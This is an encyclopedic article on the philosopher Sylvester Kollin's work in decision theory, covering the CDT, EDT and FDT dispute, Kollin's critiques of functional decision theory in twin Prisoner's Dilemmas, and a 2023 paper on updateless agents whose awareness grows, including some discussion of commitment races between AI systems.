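# Sylvester Kollin: career and work in decision theory

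## Education, fellowship and collaborators

Sylvester Kollin is a doctoral student in practical philosophy at Stockholm University who works on decision theory, the study of which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. In the summer of 2022 they held a research fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity with offices in London that studies how advanced AI could lead to suffering on a vast scale. Kollin posts on the discussion site LessWrong as SMK. In two posts from 2022, Kollin disputes supporters' claims for functional decision theory. In a 2023 paper with Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton, Kollin examines what an agent should do about a commitment once it thinks of a possibility it had missed.

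### Mathematics and the 2022 fellowship

The earliest publicly recorded stage of Kollin's career is an undergraduate degree in mathematics. In an undated profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, Kollin listed their interests as decision theory, formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence) and reducing s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale).

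The few comments under that profile are already about these subjects. In one, Kollin wrote that casting your vote plausibly gives you evidence that other people decided to vote too. The correlation with any one stranger is very low, he wrote, but the effect could be substantial in a large enough population. He qualified this in a footnote, noting that you might correlate more strongly with people who would vote for the other party. In two other comments, he pointed readers to papers by the philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg on how to combine your own probabilities with someone else's.

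CLR works on the last of the three interests and draws on the other two. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), it began in 2011 as a student group in Switzerland, and its members coined the term "s-risk" in 2016, when it was called the Foundational Research Institute. CLR worries about scenarios in which a significant fraction of future sentient beings are locked into intense misery. In 2022, its staff believed that such a lock-in would most likely involve transformative AI, so they spent most of their research effort on AI conflict, studying how to prevent AI systems from fighting or threatening one another with catastrophic results. This work overlaps with Cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems with different goals can cooperate and avoid conflict.

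CLR's 2022 summer research fellowship offered nine weeks of full-time work from June, preferably in the London office, at £4,000 a month (Chi 2022, *Apply to CLR as a researcher or summer research fellow!*). Fellows would choose a research project with a CLR supervisor, meet the supervisor weekly, attend team meetings and occasionally present their work. CLR asked for no formal qualifications and said that past fellows had included undergraduates and high school students. After a first form, applicants had three weeks to write a research proposal of up to two pages and two shorter sketches, followed by an interview. The previous year, 79 people had applied for the fellowship and CLR had made thirteen offers.

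According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship* page, the fellowship's main purpose was career development, and some fellows took more than a month to settle on their main project. Fellows did not have to produce finished papers.

Nine people took part in the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) 2022 fellowship, and CLR's *Team* page still lists Kollin among them. According to the annual review, Kollin published two posts on decision theory in connection with the fellowship. Of the other fellows, Mia Taylor joined CLR's staff, Hjalmar Wijk went to the AI safety organisation ARC, and David Udell moved on to other alignment research. Neither the current staff page nor an older one shows Kollin in a permanent post.

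According to the review, CLR staff leave much of their research unpublished because they think raising the salience of s-risks could be harmful. Kollin may therefore have written more that summer than those two posts, but nothing on record shows whether he did.

### Why an organisation worried about AI conflict studies decision theory

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works to prevent suffering, is interested in decision theory largely because of an argument called Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds (ECL). The universe may be large enough to contain many other agents far beyond any causal contact with us, some of whom reason much as we do. If so, our acting in ways that are good by their values makes it more likely that they act in ways that are good by ours. One possible upshot, according to CLR, is that we should try to maximise an impartial weighted sum of the values of agents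 across the universe.

Whether this argument works depends on which decision theory is right. If only an act's causal effects count, distant agents can be ignored and the case for ECL mostly fails. If what an act indicates about the choices of similar agents also counts, it could matter far more than everything we cause. CLR also thought that the answer matters for AI design. By ECL's standards, an AI system that served its makers' values perfectly would still do badly if it could not cooperate with agents whose values differ.

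Kollin's first post, *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022), sets aside Newcomb's problem, the most famous puzzle in the field, partly because situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma matter more for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

A second reason is AI conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at CLR, argued in 2019 that advanced agents could end up in a similar commitment race, in which each gains by committing before the others and so commits before it has thought enough. An agent that sticks to its original plan whatever it later learns is like a driver without a steering wheel. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin say that agents known to behave this way have a strategic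 advantage in such a race, and worry that early AI systems might adopt a hasty and badly designed version of this behaviour.

### Co-authors and commenters

Both of Kollin's co-authors came from the part of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) that studies AI conflict. Jesse Clifton wrote CLR's 2019 research agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI, and in 2022 led its causes of conflict research group. An older version of CLR's *Team* page lists him as Executive Director and a PhD student in statistics, mainly interested in using game theory and machine learning to promote cooperation among AI systems. He is now on CLR's board of trustees.

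Nicolas Macé completed a PhD and a postdoc in theoretical physics before coming to CLR as a Summer Research Fellow in 2021, a year before Kollin. Macé then accepted a full-time research analyst post in Clifton's group, to work on the mechanisms behind cooperation and conflict. The current staff page lists Macé only as a past fellow.

The paper is dated 10 July 2023 on LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* topic page. Its authors are listed as Macé, Clifton and Kollin, an order that is not alphabetical and so probably reflects how much each contributed. The three do not say who did what, or whether the project grew out of Kollin's fellowship the summer before. Kollin's author page at the Center on Long-Term Risk lists only this paper, not the 2022 posts.

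Other people also read drafts. The first post thanks Caspar Oesterheld for discussion and comments, and also thanks Tristan Cook, James Faville, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lukas Finnveden. Its footnotes credit Oesterheld and Finnveden with particular suggestions. None of the five is a co-author, and the thanks do not show that they agreed with the argument.

Most of them had ties to CLR. Oesterheld was a researcher there from 2016 to 2018, wrote the paper that introduced ECL, and went on to a PhD in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University while continuing to mentor CLR's summer fellows. Cook was a fellow in 2021 and is now CLR's managing director. Faville was a fellow in the same summer as Kollin and is now a research affiliate who works on acausal interactions, in which agents can bear on each other's choices without causal contact. Kokotajlo was Lead Researcher until mid-2022 and then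 moved to OpenAI. Finnveden was a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy by the end of 2022.

Kollin's earlier readers Oesterheld, Cook, Faville and Finnveden appear again in the acknowledgements of the 2023 paper, along with Anthony DiGiovanni of CLR, Martín Soto, Guillaume Corlouer, Burkhard Schipper and Tomas Bueno Momčilović. CLR does not say who supervised Kollin during the fellowship. The first post thanks Oesterheld ahead of the others, and CLR says that supervisors may sometimes be outside experts, but neither fact establishes that Oesterheld was the supervisor.

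### Stockholm

Kollin later moved into academic philosophy. The *Contact* page of Stockholm University's Department of Philosophy, last updated on 15 December 2025, lists them as a doctoral student ("Doktorand"). In a later, undated version of their Effective Altruism Forum profile, Kollin replaced "Maths undergrad" with "PhD-student @ Stockholm University".

The Institute for Futures Studies, a research institute in Stockholm, lists Kollin as an affiliated researcher. There Kollin gives their main interests as decision theory, formal epistemology and normative ethics, and their dissertation topic as decision-making under severe uncertainty and unawareness. Severe uncertainty means that an agent has too little information to assign precise probabilities to the possibilities it sees, while unawareness means that it fails to conceive of some possibility and so cannot assign it any probability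 at all.

This list includes two of the three interests from the undergraduate profile. It omits s-risk reduction and adds normative ethics, which could reflect a change of priorities or just a change of audience. The dissertation topic has a clear forerunner in the 2023 paper, which is about agents whose awareness grows after they have committed themselves. An appendix to that paper cites work on awareness growth by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, and Stefánsson is a professor in the department where Kollin now studies. Neither the university's list nor the institute's page names Kollin's supervisor, and the citation does not establish that it is Stefánsson.

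Kollin does not say in their public profiles where they studied mathematics, when they graduated, whether they took a degree in philosophy before the doctorate, or what drew them to decision theory. It is also unclear whether they were still an undergraduate during the CLR fellowship and when the PhD began. The order of events is clear (mathematics before the doctorate, the fellowship in 2022, the joint paper in 2023).

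### CDT, EDT, FDT and updatelessness

Kollin's work takes for granted a dispute between three theories of rational choice, and one case is enough to separate the first of them from the other two. You and a twin must each choose, in separate rooms and without communication, whether to cooperate or defect. You both know that you reason in the same way. The LessWrong entry *Psychological Twin Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives the payoffs, which come from the paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that set out functional decision theory. Your own winnings are these:

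| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Your choice has no effect on the twin's, and defecting earns you $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so CDT recommends defecting. The twin reasons the same way, and you each leave with $1,000.

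According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act with the highest expected value, taking into account what the act is evidence for. Your cooperating is strong evidence that someone who reasons as you do has cooperated too. If *p* is the probability that the twin does whatever you do, the expected value of cooperating is *p* × $1,000,000, and the expected value of defecting is *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000. Cooperating has the higher expected value when *p* exceeds 0.5005, so with these payoffs the twin doesn't have to be close to a perfect copy of you.

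Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends cooperation, but for a different reason. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm everywhere that algorithm is run. If you and the twin run the same algorithm, either you both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each or you both defect and get $1,000 each, so the agent cooperates. Unlike the evidential reasoning, this reasoning requires the two algorithms to be the same. Kollin's first post is about what happens when they are only similar.

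EDT and FDT agree about twins, so their defenders argue over other cases, the standard one being the Smoking Lesion. Imagine that smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer. Smoking would then be bad news about your health without harming you, yet EDT seems, absurdly, to forbid it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending FDT, generalises the complaint, arguing that EDT treats spurious correlations as relevant to a decision, while CDT treats relevant ones as spurious. FDT is meant to avoid both mistakes by counting logical dependencies, such as the one between twins, and ignoring a mere common cause, such as the lesion.

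Kollin does not accept the smoking lesion example. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, they repeat a reply known as the tickle defence, which they credit to the philosophers Ellery Eells and Arif Ahmed. The lesion presumably works by giving you a desire to smoke. Because you can notice that desire before you act, smoking then gives you no further evidence about cancer, so EDT lets you smoke. If the lesion instead bypasses your beliefs and desires altogether, then on Ahmed's view smoking was never a genuine option, and the case does not test a theory of choice. The defence depends on agents being able to observe their own desires. When another commenter seemed to have in mind a case without full introspection, Kollin answered that Eells and Ahmed have convincing versions for that case too.

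The last idea, updatelessness, can apply to any of the three theories. An updateless agent follows the plan that was best by its prior beliefs, even after learning something that makes another act look better. The usual example is counterfactual mugging. Someone who can reliably predict your behaviour tosses a fair coin, tells you that you have lost, and asks you for $100. If you had won, they would have given you $10,000, but only if they had predicted that you would pay after losing.

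An agent that updates on the result refuses to pay, because it would lose $100 and get nothing back. CDT and EDT in their ordinary forms both recommend refusing, since the toss is over and paying neither causes nor indicates any gain. An updateless agent compares plans from before the toss. The plan to pay is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 and the plan to refuse is worth nothing, so it pays. Even a follower of CDT would sign a binding promise to pay before the toss, if the prediction were still to come and would take the promise into account. People disagree about what to do when nobody has signed a promise. Those who would refuse point out that you now know how the coin fell, and that the $10,000 depended on an outcome that did not happen. Those who would pay reply that people with their disposition do better on average across both possible outcomes.

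Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) combines not updating with the view of an agent as an algorithm. To distinguish the various proposals, Kollin's first post uses a scheme from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who sorts decision theories by whether they evaluate acts by conditional probability or causal-style counterfactuals, whether they update, and whether they treat the agent as a physical thing or an algorithm. These three choices give eight possible theories. Kollin classifies functional decision theory (FDT) as the updateless, algorithmic relative of causal decision theory. UDT can be causal or evidential, and the post is about the choice between those two versions.

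An updateless agent's choices depend heavily on its prior. In counterfactual mugging, with a $10,000 prize and a $100 loss, paying is the better plan if the agent's prior probability of winning the toss is above 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. Below that, the agent should refuse. This calculation also assumes that the agent had thought of both outcomes when it formed its plan, since it would have had no probability for an outcome it had never conceived of.

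## Whether functional decision theory cooperates with a similar agent

In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* (15 September 2022), Kollin argues that standard FDT defects against an agent whose algorithm is only similar to its own, but that a variant using conditional probability can still cooperate.

### Setting an output and learning an output

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state the theory with the help of a dependency graph. Some nodes in the graph stand for physical events and others for mathematical facts, such as what the agent's decision function outputs. An arrow leads from each node to whatever depends on it. The agent picks the act *a* that maximises

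E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)),

where *V* is the value of the outcome, *P* the agent's beliefs, *G* the graph and *x* the agent's observations. The "do" operation, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a node to a value, follows the arrows outwards, recalculates whatever they reach and leaves everything else alone. CDT applies this operation to the agent's physical act. FDT applies it to the output of the function, so it also changes what other systems running that function do.

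One can also drop the "do" and condition on the output. The agent then asks what it would expect if it learned that its function outputs "cooperate", and revises its beliefs about everything that this would be evidence about, including things that do not depend on its choice. Kollin calls the causal form of FDT, which uses "do", updateless causal decision theory, and the evidential form, which does not, updateless evidential decision theory.

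Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the causal form. They mention the evidential form in a footnote but set it aside because they had no formal definition of probability conditional on a false logical statement, such as "the function outputs 'cooperate'" when it in fact outputs "defect". But in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Open Philanthropy, MIRI's Rob Bensinger says that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper was meant to leave the choice open but failed to make this clear. So Kollin's title is accurate about the formula in that paper, but too strong for the whole family of theories Bensinger had in mind.

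### From approximation to defection

Kollin starts from the fact that no real agent can fully carry out the ideal theory. An agent with limited computing power might estimate expected values from random samples, or use rules of thumb when a planning problem is too big. Two agents will usually approximate the theory in different ways, and Kollin considers different approximations to be different algorithms. Kollin treats a decision theory as a table that lists an act for every possible situation. One node in the graph stands for the entire table, so changing a single entry produces a different node.

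Kollin's remaining premise is that an arrow runs from the ideal theory to each agent's approximation, but none runs between the approximations. They admit to having no great argument for this, but it seems natural if you think of an approximation as the ideal theory plus some noise. If an agent following the causal form sets the output of its own approximation, the other agent's choice doesn't change, because no arrow leads from that approximation to the other agent. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other agent chooses, so the agent defects.

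Conditioning gives a different result because learning the value of a node also gives you evidence about the nodes with arrows into it. Learning that your approximation outputs "cooperate" is some evidence that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, and so some evidence that the other agent's approximation will also output "cooperate".

As an invented example, suppose you think the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act, and each approximation independently matches it 90 per cent of the time. The two agents then act alike with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With the FDT paper's payoffs, cooperating is worth $820,000 in the evidential form and defecting $181,000. In the causal form, the other agent has a 50 per cent chance of cooperating whatever you do, so cooperating is worth $500,000 and defecting $501,000.

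The evidential form would also defect if you already knew what the ideal theory recommends. Kollin assumes that the approximations are independent once that recommendation is fixed, so your own choice would give you no further evidence about the other agent. Kollin excludes this case by requiring that nothing "screens off" the correlation. In the same exchange, MIRI's Abram Demski suggests asking how strong the correlation would be if you forgot some of what you know, and says that it usually becomes much stronger. An updateless agent can do something similar by judging from an earlier standpoint, but how much it should forget is an open question.

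Yudkowsky and Soares discuss imperfect copies. They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. A fault in one weakens the dependence between them without removing it. Their main example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects you to take that box alone and leave an open box containing $1,000. If she is right 99 per cent of the time, FDT takes only the closed box, which is worth $990,000 on average, against $11,000 for taking both.

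A predictor who models you is downstream of your algorithm, including its mistakes, and Kollin agrees that there is a good argument for the causal form taking one box in that case. A twin in another room is not modelling you, so the disagreement there is about which node a real agent can set. In the calculator example, both displays depend on the sum. An FDT agent reasons as if it were setting the sum, but on Kollin's account a real agent can set only its own display.

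*Cheating Death in Damascus* applies the standard reasoning to a twin who runs "(a close approximation of) my algorithm". Kollin objects that the paper does not explain why a close approximation would be enough. A full specification of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, which the paper leaves to future work.

### How likely an exact copy has to be

Kollin accepts in principle that your output determines the other agent's if that agent happens to use exactly your approximation. But there are so many ways to approximate a theory, probably infinitely many, that in Kollin's view "the probability would not suffice". They give no figures, but the claim is easy to test with the FDT paper's payoffs.

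Say the other agent is an exact copy with probability *q*, and otherwise cooperates with a probability *r* that does not depend on you. The expected values are:

- Cooperating: *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × *r* × $1,000,000
- Defecting: $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × *r* × $1,000,000

The terms containing *r* cancel, so the causal form cooperates whenever *q* exceeds 0.1 per cent. The evidential form cooperates when the chance that the twin acts the same way exceeds 50.05 per cent, the same threshold as ordinary EDT. Both figures are calculated from the payoffs in the FDT paper, but neither appears there or in Kollin's work.

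The two figures differ widely but express the same condition. The other agent's chance of cooperating must be more than 0.1 percentage points higher if you cooperate than if you defect. The causal form counts only the part of that difference due to exact identity, while the evidential form counts any correlation.

One in a thousand is a low threshold, and even if there are infinitely many possible approximations, a few of them could have most of the probability. Two instances of one program might well match exactly, but for agents from separate developers, let alone agents in distant parts of the universe, the chance of a match could easily be below the threshold. With these payoffs, Kollin's claim therefore needs an argument about the particular agents involved, which the post does not give.

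The probability of an exact copy that the causal form requires also depends on the stakes. When cooperating costs you the same whatever the other agent does, that probability equals the cost divided by what the other's cooperation is worth to you, which here is $1,000 / $1,000,000. If you could instead pay $1 to give the other agent $2, and they had the same option, the causal form would require a 50 per cent chance of an exact copy. Kollin's claim is much more convincing in that case, but the evidential form also becomes harder to satisfy, requiring a 75 per cent chance that the two agents act alike.

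### Attempts to rescue the causal form

Kollin's first post considers several other possible solutions. Caspar Oesterheld suggested that agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, such as a textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones, so that they would share a node for the easy cases. Kollin answers that they would have to draw the line between easy and hard cases in exactly the same place.

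This answer depends heavily on using one node to represent a whole table. If each situation had its own node, two agents that disagreed about some distant case could still share the node for this one. Kollin considers that possibility but doubts that real situations divide neatly into units that both agents would recognise. Kollin also doubts that most agents ever follow the ideal theory exactly where it matters.

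Agents might also settle on a shared way of approximating because it stands out as the obvious one (a Schelling point). Kollin finds this plausible but thinks it favours the evidential form, since it raises the correlation between similar agents, while the causal form still needs a perfect match. An agent with more computing power would also have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one. These points are fair, but the objection is stronger than they suggest. When the threshold is 0.1 per cent, a convention that produced an exact match once in a few hundred encounters would be enough.

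Lukas Finnveden proposed that agents could imitate the ideal theory. An agent that can't compute what the ideal theory recommends may still know that other agents' approximations depend on that recommendation. If it tries to do what the ideal theory would do, it will reason as if it had partial control over those agents, which in the calculator example means trying to set the sum.

Kollin thinks that imitating an ideal agent fails even when both players do it. Each player knows that its opponent is also imagining being an ideal agent. The opponent therefore believes that it is in a game between two ideal agents, and will cooperate. An ideal agent would do better by defecting against such an opponent, so both players reason their way to defecting. Kollin says it is unclear how to formalise the proposal or whether it is sound to begin with, so this argument is a reason to doubt it rather than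 a refutation.

The only commenter on the post objects to the graph itself, arguing that Kollin takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously. The commenter says that people add these nodes to get a good practical model of what happens when they decide, and that agents who care about different things may draw them differently. On this view, you can draw an arrow from your own output to a similar agent's choice.

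Adding the arrow would restore cooperation, but you would still have to decide how strong it should be. If its strength is just the correlation between the two agents, the causal form's answer is simply taken from the evidential form. Any other strength would have to be specified, and Yudkowsky and Soares call working out such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The comment still weakens Kollin's claim that the causal form "trivially" defects, because that result depends on a graph the theory does not require.

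### When exact copies see different things

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) may defect even against an exact copy of itself. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between two clones of a deterministic agent. One clone learns that it is the guard and the other that it is the inmate. If both cooperate, the guard gets 4 and the inmate 3; if both defect, the guard gets 0 and the inmate −1. The FDT paper's formula identifies an agent's node partly by the agent's observations, so the guard sets only the output for guards and the inmate sets only the output for inmates. Both defect because neither one's choice affects the other's.

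A commenter, Menotim, pointed out that the FDT paper has a footnote on this. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation. Clones who choose the policy "cooperate in either role" settle both acts with one choice. The post's author accepted the correction.

Kollin had already raised the problem of asymmetric games in 2022 and offered much the same repair. It works for ideal agents and exact copies. But two different approximations still set two different nodes when they choose policies, so the repair does not answer Kollin's main argument.

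### Agents that grow into a theory

The agents discussed so far start from an ideal theory and approximate it. Kollin thinks that AI systems may instead start with rough principles from their developers and develop something closer to a theory. Small initial differences could then leave their choices too weakly correlated for even agents using the evidential form to cooperate. Kollin responds, partly in hope, that such agents may converge as they improve, and that if they do, it would be good for them to converge on the evidential form.

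*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment in which reinforcement learning made Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, favor causal decision theory more. Researchers trained the model in Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies with the same weights and prompt. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

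At each training step, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. They scored each answer by its average result against the others in its group, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. This rule always favors defection, because a defector in a group of 16 scores 17/15 (about 1.13) points more than a cooperator, however many of the group cooperate. Yet a group averages 1 point if everyone cooperates, compared with 0 if everyone defects.

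After 70 steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 130 benchmark questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers stress that they have shown only that the effect is possible in a very simplified setting. They think developers are very unlikely to train production models on twin dilemmas like these, and the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more general multi-agent training.

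The result counts against assuming that similar agents will converge on the evidential form. These copies had identical weights, so they were about as close to twins as AI systems get, yet training moved them towards the theory on which twins defect. The result does not test Kollin's argument about approximation, because the scoring rule produced the defection even though the copies' algorithms were the same.

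### Whether any theory can "win"

The Kimi researchers' scoring rule measures each answer with the rest of its group held fixed, which is how CDT measures success. EDT would measure it differently. Kollin ends the first post by warning that every decision theory is correct by its own standard, and that no objective measure of performance stands above them. Kollin's conclusion therefore applies only if you want an updateless theory to cooperate reliably with similar opponents. In that case, the evidential form is preferable, other things being equal. Kollin gives no further argument for wanting this, and assumes that a reasonable theory should cooperate in such cases.

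Yudkowsky and Soares prefer FDT mainly because its followers end up with more utility. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, questions such arguments because for almost any pair of theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other. In a co-written post, Clifton likewise argues that "winning" offers very little guidance in choosing between decision theories.

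On 29 September 2022, two weeks after the first post, Kollin published *FDT is not directly comparable to CDT and EDT*, which raises a separate objection to the FDT papers' comparisons, that they conflate what an agent is with how it should choose. CDT and EDT, as usually stated, treat an agent as a physical thing, while FDT treats it as an algorithm. According to Kollin, this difference alone explains why FDT cooperates in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma and CDT does not. An exact twin is also you if you are your algorithm, but is someone else if you are a particular body. The theories therefore face different problems, and comparing their winnings is not meaningful.

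Kollin illustrates this with an invented "genetic decision theory", on which an agent is its genetic material. Identical twins are then a single agent, so the theory recommends that they cooperate, and it "outperforms" CDT. But that is no reason for anyone to identify with their genes. Kollin also compares the dispute to one between two utilitarians who disagree only about which beings are conscious. They will often recommend different acts, but the difference has nothing to do with ethics.

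Kollin treats the Smoking Lesion similarly. Suppose an EDT agent also thinks of itself as an algorithm, and smokes because its decision theory recommends it. It then differs from the population in which smoking was correlated with cancer, so its smoking is no evidence of cancer and it can smoke, as an FDT agent does. Kollin concludes that one should settle what an agent is before comparing decision theories. On either view of agents, the remaining difference between FDT and ordinary CDT is updatelessness, which plays no part in the twin case. Kollin adds in a footnote, which connects this to the first post, that thinking of yourself as an algorithm may explain why you settle an exact copy's choice, but that cooperating with merely similar agents also requires evidential reasoning.

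One commenter replied that the genetic view is wrong because twins with the same genes sometimes decide differently. Treating them as one agent is therefore a mistake, the commenter argued, and one that can show up in performance. Kollin agreed that the view is bad, and elsewhere in the comments accepted that accurate predictions are a proper ground for choosing between views of agency. But they rejected using a decision theory's winnings for that purpose.

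Another commenter noted that a genetic agent would lose to a relative with the same genes but a different decision theory, and asked whether theories like FDT could fail the same way. Kollin's first post suggests they could, if an agent mistook a near-copy for an exact copy.

Another commenter proposed a tournament in a simulated world full of predictors and Prisoner's Dilemmas. Kollin agreed with a different commenter that the result would depend on how often each problem came up. Kollin added that FDT agents might earn more there, but only because their beliefs about themselves were more accurate.

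One of Kollin's replies to a commenter raises a problem for the post. The commenter, who rejected the genetic view, had also called CDT "delusional" for denying that it has copies. Kollin replied that a CDT agent could know that a predictor holds a copy of it and not care, because the copy is causally isolated. That seems right. But if an agent can have all the facts about its copies and still defect, the twin case is a dispute about which facts an agent should treat as depending on its choice, as well as about what an agent is. The first question belongs to decision theory, and it is harder to separate from the second than Kollin's method requires. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, a 2026 series of LessWrong posts, also connects the two questions, arguing that the full version of LessWrong-style decision theory makes no sense without metaphysical commitments.

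## Keeping commitments when awareness grows

In his 2022 posts, Kollin takes an agent's beliefs as given. In the 2023 paper, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers that its prior left something out. They worry that early artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with roughly the full range of human abilities, will make catastrophic commitments while still unaware of important possibilities, and they want to prevent this.

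### Committing too soon

The pressure to commit so early comes from commitment races, which Kokotajlo described in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). Kokotajlo calls agents that care only about consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves. The agent that commits first therefore gets its way. An agent counts as first if the other agent learns of its commitment before committing itself, regardless of which commitment is made earlier in time.

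Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each commit to punishing bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution (the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains). The other sets the limit at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war. Kokotajlo was not sure this was a big problem, but thought AGIs could be more prone to it than people, partly because an AGI can make a lasting commitment just by altering its own code. CLR still cited Kokotajlo's post in April 2026, in a research agenda on ways of bargaining that leave no party worse off.

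Perhaps neither AGI had thought of the other's standard of fairness. That would be unawareness rather than uncertainty, like not knowing a rule exists until someone invokes it halfway through a game.

Ordinary Bayesian updating can't handle growing awareness, because it only moves probability among possibilities the agent already has. If the agent is certain that either X or Y is true, no evidence will lead it to give a third possibility, Z, a probability above zero. The agent has to set a new prior over the larger set of possibilities.

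### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores awareness growth and sticks to its plan. This keeps its choices consistent over time, but it can't account for possibilities that its first prior left out. Sometimes it can't follow the plan at all, for example when a newly discovered rule forbids the planned move. Macé and colleagues don't think this last problem is very serious, since the agent could follow the nearest plan that is still possible, or be open-minded in just those cases.

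An open-minded agent sets a new prior whenever its awareness grows. It chooses the prior it now thinks it should have had at "time 0", the moment from which it decided to be updateless. It then switches to the plan that is best by that prior among those that fit what it has already done. The paper calls this ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness. The agent takes the new possibility into account but doesn't update on evidence about whether it is true.

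The third agent in the paper behaves like the open-minded one except when changing plans would let an adversary exploit it. In those cases, it keeps to a plan it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

### Alice and the crazy predictor

The paper compares these agents in a game of Chicken. A predictor moves first, either swerving or daring. Alice sees the move and then makes her own. If both dare, they crash and Alice gets −10. If she swerves after the predictor dares, she gets −1. She gets her best result, 0, by daring after the predictor swerves.

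A normal predictor foresees Alice's whole plan and chooses the best response to it. Once he has dared, swerving is better for her than crashing, so an Alice who decides on the spot will swerve. He knows this, so he dares, and she gets −1. An updateless Alice can instead plan to dare no matter what he does. He foresees that, so he swerves and she gets 0.

Alice might instead face a "crazy" predictor, who dares whatever her plan is. She gives this a prior probability of *p*. If she always dares, she gets 0 against the normal predictor and −10 against the crazy one, an average of −10*p*. If she plans to swerve when the predictor dares, both types dare and she gets −1 for certain. Swerving is therefore the better plan when *p* is above 1/10.

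| Alice's plan | Against normal | Against crazy | Average, *p* = 0.05 | Average, *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose Alice starts out unaware of the crazy type. She plans to dare and is sure the predictor will swerve. Then he dares, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. A closed-minded Alice dares anyway, while an open-minded Alice asks what *p* should have been at time 0 and swerves if the answer is 0.2.

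If the answer is 0.05, she dares, even though she can see the crash coming. A normal predictor would have swerved against an Alice with this plan, so this one must be crazy. An agent that updated on his move would swerve. Open-minded Alice accepts the crash because, judged from time 0, the same plan gets her 0 instead of −1 in the other 95 per cent of cases. Being open-minded therefore doesn't protect her from every disaster she foresees.

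### Exploiting an open mind

A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. Suppose *p* should have been 0.2. He foresees that if he dares, she will think of the crazy type, set her new prior and swerve. So he dares, and she gets −1. If Alice had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some type of adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the agent's new best plan then does worse against that type than its old plan would have. Alice is exploitable in this sense, which shows that an agent cannot always be both unexploitable and ex-ante optimal. Macé and colleagues prove no general result about how often such exploitation happens.

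They choose optimality. When *p* is 0.2, open-mindedness gets Alice 1 point less if the predictor is normal, which he is four times out of five, and 9 points more if he is crazy. On average she gains 1 point. If she accepts the new prior and wants the best plan under it, she has to accept that some predictors will exploit her.

The unexploitable agent always dares in this game, as the closed-minded one does. It would dare even if *p* were 0.9, when daring is worth −9 on average and swerving −1. The three authors think this puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation, and in Chicken they are clearly right, because the agent gives up 8 points on average to deny 1 point to a predictor it will rarely meet.

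The normal predictor's trick doesn't always work. If *p* should have been 0.05, Alice still dares after she thinks of the crazy type, so a normal predictor who dared would crash. He can exploit her only if she should have given the possibility he reveals a high enough prior.

### How to set the new prior

Alice's decision now depends on *p*. The paper doesn't say how to choose *p*, and its model takes a theory of priors as an input. One option it mentions, as an unrealistic illustration, is the principle of indifference, which gives every hypothesis the same probability. Alice would then set *p* at ½ and swerve. But the result depends on how she divides up the hypotheses. If she distinguished fifteen sorts of normal predictor, indifference would give the crazy one a probability of 1/16, and she would dare. A slightly more realistic approach, according to the paper, is for her to think about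 the evolutionary processes that might have shaped her opponents, and how often those processes would produce one who never swerves.

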